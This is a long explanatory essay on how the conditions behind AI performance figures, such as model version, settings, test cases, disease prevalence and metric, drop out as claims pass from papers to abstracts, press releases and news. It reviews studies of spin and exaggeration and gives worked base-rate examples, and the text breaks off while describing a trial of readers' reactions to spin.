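# How the conditions attached to AI performance claims get lost as claims travel

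## What conditions does an AI performance figure depend on?

A performance claim is a statement of how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system does something, usually with a number. For example, a program might find 94% of the tumours in a set of scans, or a driverless car might have fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Researchers publish such figures as findings, companies use them in advertisements, and hospitals, firms and governments consult them when deciding what to buy or permit. Each figure comes from a test and, strictly speaking, holds only for that test. The circumstances the result depends on are its conditions, and the words that state them in a document are caveats. If a text leaves out a caveat, the result still depends on the condition, but readers of that text cannot tell when to rely on the number.

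### The full form of a claim

The maker of a phone app that names birds from photographs might advertise it as "95% accurate". The full claim might be that version 3.1 of the app, with location switched on and one guess per photo, gave the right species for 95% of 2,000 sharp daytime photographs of British garden birds in May 2026, while members of a local birdwatching club managed 80%. This fuller claim includes the system and its version, the task, the test setup, the cases tested, the comparator, the metric and the date. Changing any of these could change the figure or how it should be interpreted.

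A performance claim should include the app's version, because an update can change what the app does without changing its name. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) calls such details a system's identity conditions, and includes among them whether a model is the general one or a further-trained variant. A performance figure also depends on the task. Naming a bird's species from a photo is a different task from detecting that the photo has a bird in it, and a good score on one is little evidence of a good score on the other.

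The test setup is how the testers ran the system. With location switched off, the app could no longer rule out birds that live only in Peru. For a language model, the setup includes the prompt, any tools such as web search, whether the model may reason at length before it answers, and how many attempts it gets. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes a made-up but typical medical study that tests a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, with reasoning off and no tools or web search. The study's abstract concludes that large language models "fail at clinical diagnosis". The test may have been sound, but the abstract applies a result from one small model, run without most of its aids, to large language models in general.

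A performance figure depends on which cases were tested. Sharp pictures of robins, for example, are easier to identify than blurred pictures of gulls at dusk. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, an analysis of how test results come to support larger claims, asks for the rule used to select the test cases. A broad label such as "legal tasks" is not enough, because the legal tasks in an exam may hardly resemble those in a law firm. The choice of cases can change the figure greatly. *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network* describes a model that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The model found 58.3% of atrial fibrillation cases in one collection of heart recordings and 99.2% in another.

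How good a figure looks depends on what it is compared with. A score of 95% looks good beside the club's 80% but poor beside a professional's 99%. The comparison also has to cover the same work. In *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) criticise a CNN story which reported that AI may diagnose disease as well as health professionals do. They point out that diagnosis has many steps and that the tools perform only a small part of it.

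The metric is the rule that turns outputs into a score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that a metric usually yields a single number for a given task and dataset. The app would score higher if a correct name anywhere among five suggestions counted as a success. The result also depends on the date of the test, because software and the conditions it is used in change. Garden birds in January differ from those in May, and a year later the rival apps will have changed too.

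Other writers list the conditions slightly differently. Reynolds uses five headings (object, population, conditions, outcome and period), while *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of tests for AI systems that do research, adds the claim that the test was meant to support. These lists differ much less from one another than from ordinary practice. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) observes that leaderboards and developers' documents usually give only a model, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions with a scoring rule) and a score. Its example is "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH". This figure is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one version of the benchmark, in results from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Even this fuller description omits the prompt and the settings, for which the cards have separate fields.

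### How a true figure changes its meaning

Some conditions can change without affecting the headline number. Medical testing is the standard example. A test's sensitivity is the share of ill people it correctly flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. Suppose both are 90% and a hospital gives the test to 10,000 people.

| | Half have the disease | 1% have the disease |
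|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 5,000 | 100 |
| Ill people flagged (true positives) | 4,500 | 90 |
| Healthy people flagged (false positives) | 500 | 990 |
| Correct results overall | 9,000 (90%) | 9,000 (90%) |
| Share of positive results that are right | 90% | about 8% |

Accuracy, the share of all results that are right, stays at 90% however many people are ill, because the test does equally well on the ill and the healthy. The share of positive results that are right depends on *p*, the proportion of people who have the disease. That share is 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)), so when *p* is small, false alarms from the healthy majority far outnumber the real cases. In the right-hand column, eleven of every twelve people with a positive result are healthy. "90% accurate" is true in both columns, but after a positive result a doctor might reasonably start planning treatment in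 the first and should order another test in the second. A negative result is very reassuring in the second column, where only 10 of the 8,920 people whom the test clears are ill. High accuracy is not impressive there, since a test that pronounced everybody healthy would be right 99% of the time.

A small rise in the proportion of people who have a disease can make a model's positive results much more reliable. *Leveraging AI-enhanced digital health with consumer devices for scalable cardiovascular screening* describes a hypothetical model with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Fewer than one in ten of its positive results are correct when 1% of people have the disease, but about a third are correct at 5% and about half at 10%.

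The share of a model's positive results that are correct depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. *Routine Laboratory-Based Machine Learning for Discriminating Multiple Myeloma from Clinical Mimickers* reports a model that identifies multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, from routine laboratory results. In the study, 48.1% of patients had the disease, and 93.1% of the model's positive results were correct. The researchers projected that this second figure would fall to 43.4% in a general haematology clinic, where 5% of patients have myeloma, and to 12.7% in the general population, where they assumed 1% do.

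Those projections optimistically assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new setting. Both changed for the heart-rhythm model. In the recordings where it found only 58.3% of cases, it almost never raised a false alarm (specificity was 99.3%). Where it found 99.2% of cases, its specificity was 89.7%. Which performance is preferable depends on the use. The same study calculated that if 2% of people had the condition, 63% of positives would be correct at the error rates from the first set of recordings, compared with 53% at those from a third set, where sensitivity was far higher. The first set's performance could therefore be more useful for mass screening, even though the model missed more cases.

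An average over different kinds of patient also hides how performance varies between them. Suppose a program has a sensitivity of 92% in nine tenths of patients and 60% in the remaining tenth, perhaps because their scans come from an older machine. The overall sensitivity is 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 60 = 88.8%. Among 1,000 people with the disease, the program misses 72 of the 900 in the larger subgroup and 40 of the 100 in the smaller one, so a tenth of the patients account for more than a third of the misses. A hospital that uses only the older machine should expect a sensitivity near 60%, but it could not tell this from the overall figure, which would be the same if the program found 88.8% of cases in every subgroup.

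*Position* (Oh, 2026) analysed ten public leaderboards for AI models and found that in more than half of the comparisons between top models, the leader lacked at least one property that people assume a leader has, such as a meaningfully large lead or a lead across most of the tasks. Often the advantage came from a few unusual datasets. Someone who chose the top model for a different kind of work might not benefit from that advantage at all.

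### Which omissions mislead

The full claim about the bird app takes about forty words, which is too long for a headline, and the advertisement uses two. Every summary leaves out some conditions. An omission is a problem only if the condition is material, meaning that removing it would change what a reader should conclude or do.

Accountants have long used a similar idea. Under the international accounting standards, IFRS, a fact is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably influence what investors, lenders and other creditors decide. Financial statements cannot contain everything these people need, but a company must include material information in them even if it has already published it elsewhere. The parallel is imperfect, since accounts are supposed to be comprehensive and a press release is not. Still, it answers the common defence that a condition missing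 from a press release is stated in the paper, because that is little help to someone who will only see the press release.

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was over 98% accurate across all types of text. According to the complaint summarised in the US Federal Trade Commission's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the tool's model had been trained to classify only academic writing, and on other AI-generated text it was right about 53% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Customers mostly submitted marketing copy, so the claim left out a condition, "on academic writing", that made the tool useless to them. The omission would have mattered much less to a university checking essays. Whether a condition is material therefore depends on the reader as well as the result, and a writer addressing the general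 public has to consider what several kinds of reader might do with the claim. The Commission, which enforces the law on deceptive advertising, later approved a final order that bars the company from making such claims without competent and reliable evidence.

Leaving readers to work out which conditions matter does not work well. *Fostering trustworthy information* notes that people who use research findings have trouble telling which uncertainties are academic details and which matter for policy. Listing every condition does not solve the problem either, because readers can miss the important one in a long list.

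A claim can omit some conditions without misleading readers. If the bird app scored between 94% and 96% on thirty models of phone, in every season and in several countries, its maker could rightly leave the phone, season and country out of the claim. According to Reynolds, where the conditions of a test differ from those of use, somebody has to show that the difference is harmless. That takes evidence from tests that vary the condition the summary leaves out. A thousand more photographs from the same garden would make the 95% more precise but would not show how well the app works on gulls.

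### The route from paper to decision

A claim usually starts in a full research paper and moves to the paper's abstract, then to a press release, a news story, and a marketing or policy document. Finally, someone decides whether to deploy the system. The later texts tend to be shorter, and their writers often work from the previous version rather than the original. Press releases are a major source for a third of the medical reports in American newspapers, according to *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*. A journalist who relies on a press release can pass on only the conditions still in it.

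In 2022 researchers in Chicago published a model that forecasts crime about a week ahead in small squares of a city. Their abstract gave a mean "area under the curve" of about 90%. This metric measures ranking. Given one square where a crime followed and one where none did, the model assigns the first a higher risk score about nine times in ten. The University of Chicago's press release, *Algorithm predicts crime a week in advance*, reported this as "about 90% accuracy". Bloomberg's *Algorithm Claims to Predict Crime in U.S. Cities Before it Happens* (2022) then said the tool "touts 90% accuracy". It also described the squares, which are 1,000 feet across, as 1,000 square feet, a thousandth of their real area. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that nothing in the story helps readers understand what 90% accuracy means.

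The slip is less clear-cut than it looks, because the paper also reports an accuracy of 93% to 94% for Chicago. For six other cities, it reports 80% to 86%. But high accuracy is weak evidence of skill when events are rare, as with the disease that 1% of people have. If a crime occurs on 7% of days, close to the rate in the Chicago data, a forecaster who predicted "no crime" every day would be right 93% of the time.

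Benchmark figures also have official uses. Eriksson and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several provisions, including those for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. The system a firm deploys often differs from the one tested, because the firm combines the model with a database, instructions and human checkers. Reynolds gives an invented example in which a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the testers supply the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a product that looks the texts up for itself. Even if both figures are accurate, one in five of the reviewed memos would be defective if the product overlooked a controlling precedent in 20% of requests. Neither the test nor the review would detect these omissions, because the test involved no searching and the lawyers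 checked only the citations in the drafts.

Scores for language models appear on company blogs, on leaderboards and in model cards (the documents developers publish to describe a model), as Reuel and colleagues describe. From there, they can reach a buyer without any paper or news story in between.

A performance claim can also come before the measurement. Reynolds says companies advertised their AI legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented or false statements) because the tools drew on trusted databases. The advertisements included no measurements. Magesh and colleagues later tested the products and found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries for both the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools.

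## How much is already missing from the paper's own abstract?

Researchers usually give the first short account of a test in their paper's abstract. They know the test's conditions better than anyone who retells the result later. Many people read only the abstract, because the full paper is long or behind a paywall.

### From one model to "AI"

Gringras and Salahshoor, whose hypothetical diagnosis study was an example above, have made the largest count of what abstracts leave out. They searched OpenAlex, a free index of academic work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" or "Claude". Of the 112,303 records they found, they kept the 18,574 papers that tested at least one named language model on an applied task, such as one in medicine, law or coding, and gave a numerical result.

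A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, extracted the data because reading so many papers by hand would have cost far too much. It received each paper's title and abstract with a fixed set of instructions, and recorded whether the paper qualified, which models its researchers had tested, which settings the abstract mentioned, and whether the conclusion concerned the tested model or AI as a class. For example, "LLMs struggle with legal reasoning" is a conclusion about the class, while "GPT-4 struggled with these contracts" is about the tested model.

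Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI as a class (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). DeepSeek flagged 41% of the abstracts whose full papers were available and 43% of the rest. Gringras and Salahshoor corrected these figures using a sample they coded by hand. In that sample, DeepSeek flagged only about three quarters of the abstracts they had coded as class-level, and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. If the true share is *t*, DeepSeek should flag roughly 0.76*t* + 0.05(1 − *t*) of all abstracts, which is 42% when *t* is about 52%.

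The correction depends on 231 hand-coded papers. Only two of them come from outside the five main fields (medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning), although such papers make up more than a third of the corpus. Leaving those papers uncorrected lowers the estimate to 48.5%. The two coders, who were the researchers themselves, agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 on the 177 papers both thought eligible (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model directed by one of them settled their disagreements, although their plan had called for an independent third reviewer. The share would be 50.2% using one coder's labels and 58.6% using the other's, so the data support no estimate more precise than "about half".

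A conclusion about the class is not always an overgeneralisation (a claim about a wider class of systems, people or situations than the researchers tested). The count includes abstracts that generalise from many leading models as well as those that generalise from a single cheap one. An abstract can also name its model in one sentence and draw a conclusion about "AI" in the next, so an attentive reader still knows which model was tested. Class-level conclusions do seem to be becoming more common. In the hand-coded sample, they appeared in 42% of papers from 2022 to 2024 and 60% of those from 2025 and 2026.

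In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding test, applied to whole papers by people rather than a language model. They took 91 much-cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025 and sorted the systems into five types: rules written by hand, learned rules that experts can inspect, learned rules that they cannot ("black boxes"), general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, and agents that act on their own. They counted a paper as overgeneralising if at least one of its conclusions went beyond the type of system it had studied and the difference mattered for the conclusion's validity or policy relevance, and 41% of the papers did this. Keppeler and colleagues (2025), for instance, paired people with a black-box tool and drew conclusions about "AI advice" in general. In 55% of the papers, there was too little detail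 to place the system in any of the five types, so readers cannot judge how far the findings extend.

One author coded each of these papers, and a second reviewed every flagged claim and kept 128 of the 148 flags. Rystrøm and colleagues call the resulting rates conservative because the second coder could remove flags but not add ones the first had missed. That is fair, but the second coder also knew that a colleague had already flagged the claim, which makes it easier to agree. The researchers had too few papers coded twice to estimate how often two people would reach the same verdict independently. The 41% is the share of papers with at least one overreaching conclusion, so the share of conclusions that overreach could be much smaller.

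### Settings missing from the full paper too

Opening the full paper often doesn't help a reader who doubts its abstract. Gringras and Salahshoor could get machine-readable full texts for about a quarter of their corpus, and extracted more information from them. Only 18.4% of these papers (877 of 4,757) stated when the test took place. The extraction instructions excluded substitutes such as the submission date or the model's release date. The test date appeared in 28% of medical papers and 5% of coding papers.

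Many recent models have a reasoning mode that testers can often switch on or off. Among papers that tested such models, 2.2% of abstracts (23 of 1,044) and 21.2% of full texts (111 of 524) disclosed the setting. The comparison is rough because the two samples contain different papers, and the full-text sample includes some newer models that the abstract sample leaves out. Still, it suggests two separate problems. About a fifth of papers report the setting but mostly omit it from their abstracts. The other four fifths do not report it anywhere, so an abstract-writer or journalist could not recover it from the paper.

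Papers disclose some settings far more often than others. Of the full texts, 71.9% described how the researchers had prompted the model, but only 5.6% of those testing a model that could use tools reported whether it had access to them. Some of these omissions are harmless, since a paper that never mentions web search probably tested a model without it. But only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to their model, and none of the 705 papers in education did. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, to fill these gaps.

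### How far behind the tested models were

Missing settings are one part of what Gringras and Salahshoor call the publication elicitation gap, the distance between the systems that papers test and the systems that readers think the papers are about. The other two parts are temporal lag, where a better model had come out by the time of the test, and tier lag, where researchers tested a weaker model although a stronger one from the same family and about the same time was available, such as GPT-4o mini when they could have used GPT-4o. Gringras and Salahshoor do not add the three parts together, and they leave readers to decide how much each matters.

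They measured the distance with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. They compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, somewhat more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year. Among the 4,014 papers for which a stronger sibling existed, the median shortfall against that sibling was 12.63 points. This second number is less informative than it looks, because it excludes papers without a stronger sibling and because 2,588 of the 4,014 cases involve a single pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

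The direction of the main result is solid, but its size is uncertain because papers often omit the details needed to measure it. Since most papers give no test date, the researchers assumed a date 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Many papers also name only "ChatGPT", without a version, and the main analysis counts these as GPT-3.5 Turbo. If they had all used the best model available in ChatGPT at the time, the median gap for the whole corpus would be 2.21 points.

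Gringras and Salahshoor also tested whether papers with negative conclusions had used weaker models than papers with positive ones, as would be expected if many reported failures of AI were due to old models. They found no clear difference. The models in negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the frontier, with a confidence interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away. Among journal articles, the models in negative papers were slightly further from the frontier than those in positive papers, while among arXiv preprints they were slightly closer. DeepSeek's positive and negative labels were also a little less reliable than the researchers had planned for, agreeing with the settled hand-coded labels at a kappa of 0.72, against a minimum of 0.75.

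A paper on GPT-3.5 can be entirely right about GPT-3.5 even when better models exist, and nobody re-ran these tests on newer models to see which conclusions would change. No human panel coded the whole corpus either. In the sample that the two researchers coded, they often disagreed about which model was a paper's main one (kappa 0.68, below their own minimum of 0.80). Their registered plan required them to stop and revise the procedure at that point, but they carried on and later replaced the coders' judgement with a mechanical rule that picks the highest-scoring model in each paper. This probably did little harm to the main finding, since picking the listed model that was furthest behind would have raised the median gap to 14 points, and picking the closest would have left it at 10.45. Their search also found only about 60% of the relevant papers in the two subject areas where they checked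 its coverage.

### Recommending a model before testing it elsewhere

Medical researchers have studied abstracts for longer, usually looking for spin, which is reporting, intended or not, that makes a result look better than the data support. Much of this work concerns prediction models, which estimate the chance that a patient has a disease or will develop one. A crucial condition on any claim about such a model's performance is where the test data came from. External validation means testing the model on data from a different place or time than the data used to develop it. Without that, a good result may hold only for the hospital that supplied the data.

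Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review finds "spin" practices and poor reporting standards*, examined 152 studies of machine learning prediction models from 2018 and 2019. In their main text, 74 of 133 studies (56%) recommended clinical use without any external validation. Only 21 abstracts recommended using the model in daily practice, but 20 of them did so without external validation. Applying this criterion takes less judgement than most, because a coder only has to establish whether the paper recommends use and whether anyone tested the model elsewhere. Abstracts also left out the margin of error somewhat more often than main texts when reporting discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients by risk. Of those that gave a discrimination figure, 75% of abstracts and 65% of main texts included no margin of error.

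*Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2023) compared the abstracts and main texts of 62 cancer studies from 2019. Two reviewers extracted the data from each paper, and a third settled disagreements.

| Number of the 62 studies that | Abstract | Main text |
|---|---|---|
| report discrimination | 38 | 47 |
| report calibration | 3 | 11 |
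| recommend testing the model in other settings as the next step | 4 | 21 |
| recommend clinical use as the next step | 12 | 11 |
| give no clear next step | 40 | 7 |

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks are correct, so that about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% turn out to have the disease. A model can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. As Dhiman and colleagues point out, adding ten percentage points to everyone's predicted risk would make the predictions too high without changing the ranking. A doctor who treats patients above a certain risk would then treat too many, and almost none of these abstracts would help the doctor see the problem.

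The rows on next steps show most clearly that abstracts omit some statements more often than others. Advice to test the model elsewhere appears in 21 main texts but only four abstracts, while advice to use it appears about equally often in both. None of the 11 studies whose main text recommended clinical use had assessed whether decisions based on the model would benefit patients. Limited space explains only part of the difference, because advice to test a model in other hospitals can be stated as briefly as advice to use it.

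Comparisons with earlier models were weak even in the main texts. In 32 studies, the researchers compared their model with previously published ones, and in 19 they said theirs was better. Only one of the 32 tested the old and new models on the same data. The others compared their results with the published figures, which came from different patients.

Seven of the 62 abstracts were inconsistent with their own papers, for example on the sample size or the conclusion. The review itself has a small inconsistency of this kind. Its abstract gives a figure of 27% for studies whose results did not match their stated methods, but its main text gives 15 of 62, or 24%.

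A more recent study by Yuan and Tan, *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, presented at the Peer Review Congress, examined 423 medical AI papers from 2023 and found that 24% recommended clinical use in the main text without external validation in the same study. The difference between this figure and the earlier 56% doesn't show that practice has improved, because the 2023 sample includes many kinds of medical AI study besides prediction models, and the two percentages have different bases.

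### Strong words

Judging language is harder than checking whether a validation took place. Dhiman and colleagues searched for words such as "novel", "excellent" and "accurate", read each in context, and counted it only if the study's methods and results did not justify it. They found unjustified strong words in 35 of the 62 papers (56%), and in the abstracts of 17. One abstract they list as an example described a model as "superior to conventional statistical methods". Many such comparisons were unfair because the researchers let the machine learning model fit complicated patterns but used the plainest possible version of the statistical model.

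Yuan and Tan adapted their criteria partly from *SPIN-PM*, a framework for identifying spin in prediction model studies that a panel of experienced researchers agreed on and published in 2024. In 56% of the papers, the abstract's conclusion focused selectively on the statistically significant results. Strong statements such as "clearly shows" appeared in the main text of 71%. They judged that 48% of abstracts used qualifiers such as "might" and "very" to hint at stronger findings than the evidence probably warranted. Including "might" is odd because it normally weakens a claim, and another coder could reasonably count "the model might help doctors" as a caveat. One reviewer collected the data and a second looked only at the cases the first was unsure about, so there is no measure of how often two people would have agreed. The 24% for untested recommendations is probably the most reliable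 of these figures and the 48% the least reliable.

Counting words also treats a slight exaggeration and a gross one alike. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, tried to measure the degree of exaggeration. They took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers submitted to two machine learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and had language models find the relevant evidence in the rest of each paper. The models then scored each claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated). This tests whether a claim fits its evidence more directly than a list of suspicious words does, and it allows for claims that are true in some cases but stated too broadly. The human check was small, with two evaluators rating 30 claims each. The automated scores agreed with theirs at 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. That is good enough for comparing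 large groups of papers, but I would not use it to accuse any one of them of overstatement.

In *Metric selection and promotional language in health artificial intelligence*, Graham and Ghotra (2021) asked whether the choice of metric is associated with promotional language. They studied two composite metrics: the area under the curve (AUC), the ranking measure that the University of Chicago reported as "90% accuracy" in its press release, and F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct. A doctor can't work out from either one how many false alarms to expect. Two people labelled 922 sentences from abstracts as promotional or not, and a program trained on those labels classified the sentences in 1,200 other health AI abstracts. A sentence counted as promotional if it compared the system favourably with experts or earlier systems, praised it in superlatives,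 or claimed that it would generalise, was fit for clinical use or met regulatory standards.

The labellers agreed on 94.5% of sentences (kappa 0.825), partly because they only had to identify a kind of sentence, not decide whether it was justified. Even a true statement that a program outperformed radiologists counts as promotional under this definition, so the results measure enthusiasm rather than spin.

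Abstracts that reported AUC had a 12% higher rate of promotional sentences, and those that reported F1 had a 16% higher rate. The average abstract had 2.67 such sentences, so the difference for AUC is about one extra sentence in every three abstracts. Graham and Ghotra argue that even modest increases matter, and cite a trial in which a single overstated sentence led to a wrong assessment of the results in 44% of cases. But the average difference for AUC is smaller than the full sentence tested in that trial, and many of the sentences they counted may have been accurate. A survey of abstracts also can't establish their conclusion that using composite metrics can increase promotional language, because researchers whose models perform well may be more inclined both to report an AUC and to promote their results.

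## What do press releases and news stories change?

The University of Chicago's press release reported a ranking measure as "about 90% accuracy", and Bloomberg repeated the figure. One case can't show how often this happens, or whether press officers or journalists are usually responsible. To find out, researchers match many papers with the press releases and news stories about them, and rate how strong the claims in each text are. When a news story makes a stronger claim than the paper, they check whether the press release had already done so.

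### Comparing papers, releases and stories

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues checked 462 press releases on health research, which 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, and 668 related news stories against the original papers. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice more direct than the paper's, causal claims stronger than the paper's when the study had only found a correlation, and conclusions about people drawn from research on animals, cells or simulations. The last two usually involve dropping a condition. "In mice" limits a result to the population tested, much as "on academic writing" limited the result for Workado's detector to the type of text tested.

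The researchers rated causal claims on a seven-point scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is low on the scale, "might increase cancer risk" is higher, and "increases cancer risk" is at the top. They rated each release and news story on its headline and first two sentences, and each paper on the strongest statement in its abstract or discussion. Because they searched much more of each paper's text for a strong claim, the method probably undercounts exaggeration.

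Comparing a press release with its paper misses any exaggeration already in the paper, so a release that repeats an abstract's overgeneralisation counts as accurate. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 40% of health research papers based on correlations already contained causal claims.

Each set of texts took Sumner and colleagues three to four hours to code. Agreement was high on the roughly one quarter that two people coded (average kappa of 0.88). The thesis *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes an attempt to automate this comparison for press releases and abstracts.

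Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study under the same title, with 348 releases that the same universities issued in the first halves of 2014 and 2015. Two people coded everything.

| Kind of exaggeration | Year of releases | Releases that exaggerate | News that exaggerates when the release does | News that exaggerates when the release does not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
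| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% | 0.7 |
| Causal claims | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Causal claims | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% | 24 |
| Animals to humans | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |
| Animals to humans | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% | 27 |

The odds of exaggeration are the number of stories that exaggerate divided by the number that do not. The odds ratio divides the odds for stories whose press release exaggerated by the odds for the other stories. It can be much larger than the ratio of the two frequencies. In 2011, 81% of news stories that followed an exaggerated release made exaggerated causal claims, compared with 18% of other stories. Such claims were therefore about 4.5 times as common after an exaggerated release, but the odds ratio was 20. The odds ratio of 56 is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 211.

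Journalists added some exaggeration, since 10% to 18% of the 2011 stories went beyond the paper when the release had not. But the figures imply that roughly 70% to 85% of the exaggerated stories followed a release that exaggerated in the same way.

In the replication, exaggeration in press releases was still linked to exaggeration in news for causal claims and animal research, but not for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect that the definition of exaggerated advice explains the difference. If a paper links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a responsible press officer might add that people should still not eat too much of it. Under the coding scheme, this advice is an exaggeration because it isn't in the paper. Bratton and colleagues also cite an independent study of 129 Dutch university press releases, which again found a strong link between exaggeration in releases and in news.

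Exaggerated claims about humans became less common in releases between the two samples. Starting in May 2014, most of these universities signed an agreement on openness about animal research, which committed them to mention animals in relevant press releases. Bratton and colleagues think the agreement probably explains the fall. If so, it is an encouraging example of a reporting rule that kept a condition attached to a claim.

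The share of releases that exaggerate depends heavily on how researchers rank the strength of causal wording. Readers do not consistently see "might cause" as stronger than "linked to" or "associated with". Bratton and colleagues (2020) report that when all these phrases were treated as equally strong, the proportion of 2011 releases with exaggerated causal claims fell from 33% to 19%. The link between exaggeration in releases and exaggeration in the news remained strong under either definition.

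None of this proves that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some papers may be easy to exaggerate, so a press officer and a journalist could make the same mistake independently. The 2020 paper offers a weak test. Among papers that made no causal claim, the share of releases that added one fell from 28% in early 2014 to 13% in early 2015, after the original study had drawn attention to the problem. If releases influence the news, exaggeration in the news should have fallen from about 30% to 22%. It fell from 30% to 20%, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The drop in the releases may not have been a response to the study either, since 2014 could have been an unusually bad year.

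### How others summarised the study

Some accounts of the 2014 study also left out its conditions. 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news site written by physicians, reported that the releases overstated "causation, correlation, and/or impact about 40% of the time", and that news based on exaggerated releases was "about six times more likely" to exaggerate. Both figures apply only to advice. The second is an odds ratio, and exaggerated advice was about 3.4 times as common in those stories (58% against 17%). The link for advice is also the only one of the three that did not replicate. A press officer who relied on this summary wouldn't learn that the wording of the release seemed to matter most for causal claims and animal studies.

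The 40% also covers only the 213 releases for which the paper, the release or the news contained any advice. Of these, 85 exaggerated the advice. Sumner and colleagues found 183 exaggerations across all three kinds, so between 18% and 40% of the full 462 releases contained at least one, depending on how many releases exaggerated in more than one way. The study's abstract leaves out the smaller base. It gives the sample as 462 releases and then says that 40% of "the press releases" contained exaggerated advice. The 213 appears only in the methods section and the table of results.

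The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, said the "vast majority" of exaggerated claims in releases reached later reporting. But only 34 of the 60 releases with an exaggerated causal claim led to any news story, and the 81% in the table applies only to releases that received coverage. Other writers were more careful. The Independent's *Bad science reporting blamed on exaggerations in university press releases* reported three types of exaggeration. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* (Bossema, Burger and colleagues, 2019) gave the 33% and the 81% as figures for causal claims.

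### Spin that begins in the abstract

In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues examined 70 randomised trials of medical treatments with press releases from late 2009 and early 2010. They measured spin against each trial's results, so they could detect exaggeration that started with the researchers. They found a news story for 41 of the trials. Among those 41, 17 abstracts had spin in their conclusions, compared with 19 press releases and 21 news stories. Sixteen of the 17 trials with spin in the abstract had the same spin in both the release and the news. Only three of the 24 releases for the other trials introduced spin.

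This doesn't necessarily contradict Sumner and colleagues' finding that releases added a lot of exaggeration, because the two studies measured different things. Sumner and colleagues counted only what went beyond the paper, while Yavchitz and colleagues looked for practices such as ignoring a disappointing main result and emphasising a better secondary one. Researchers often do this themselves, and the press office repeats their conclusion. Together, the studies suggest that press offices pass on most of the spin they receive and sometimes add stronger claims.

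Yavchitz and colleagues also had pairs of assessors judge each treatment from the full paper, while other pairs judged it from the press release alone. Those who read the papers rated 38 of the 70 treatments beneficial, 18 neutral and 14 not beneficial. Those who read the releases rated 55 beneficial and two neutral. Most of the treatments rated neutral from the papers were rated beneficial from the releases.

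The releases kept some conditions more often than others. All 70 gave the design of the trial and 65 gave the number of patients, but only ten mentioned any limitation of the study. A release can therefore include the basic facts of a test without explaining how they limit the conclusion. The sample is small, and the coders agreed only moderately on what counted as spin (an average kappa of 0.56).

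More recently, *Critical Gaps in Medical Research Reporting by Online News Media* similarly found that online stories generally conveyed the conclusions of medical research accurately but often omitted limitations. Whenever a story disagreed with the research, it overstated the findings.

### What readers believe afterwards

In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) tested whether readers discount exaggeration. The participants were 900 members of Inspire, an online community for patients and carers. The researchers chose 30 widely shared news stories about drugs, all with spin in the headline and the text, and wrote a version of each without the spin. Ten stories covered laboratory or animal research, ten covered early trials without randomisation, and ten covered later randomised trials. Each participant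 read one version of one story and rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

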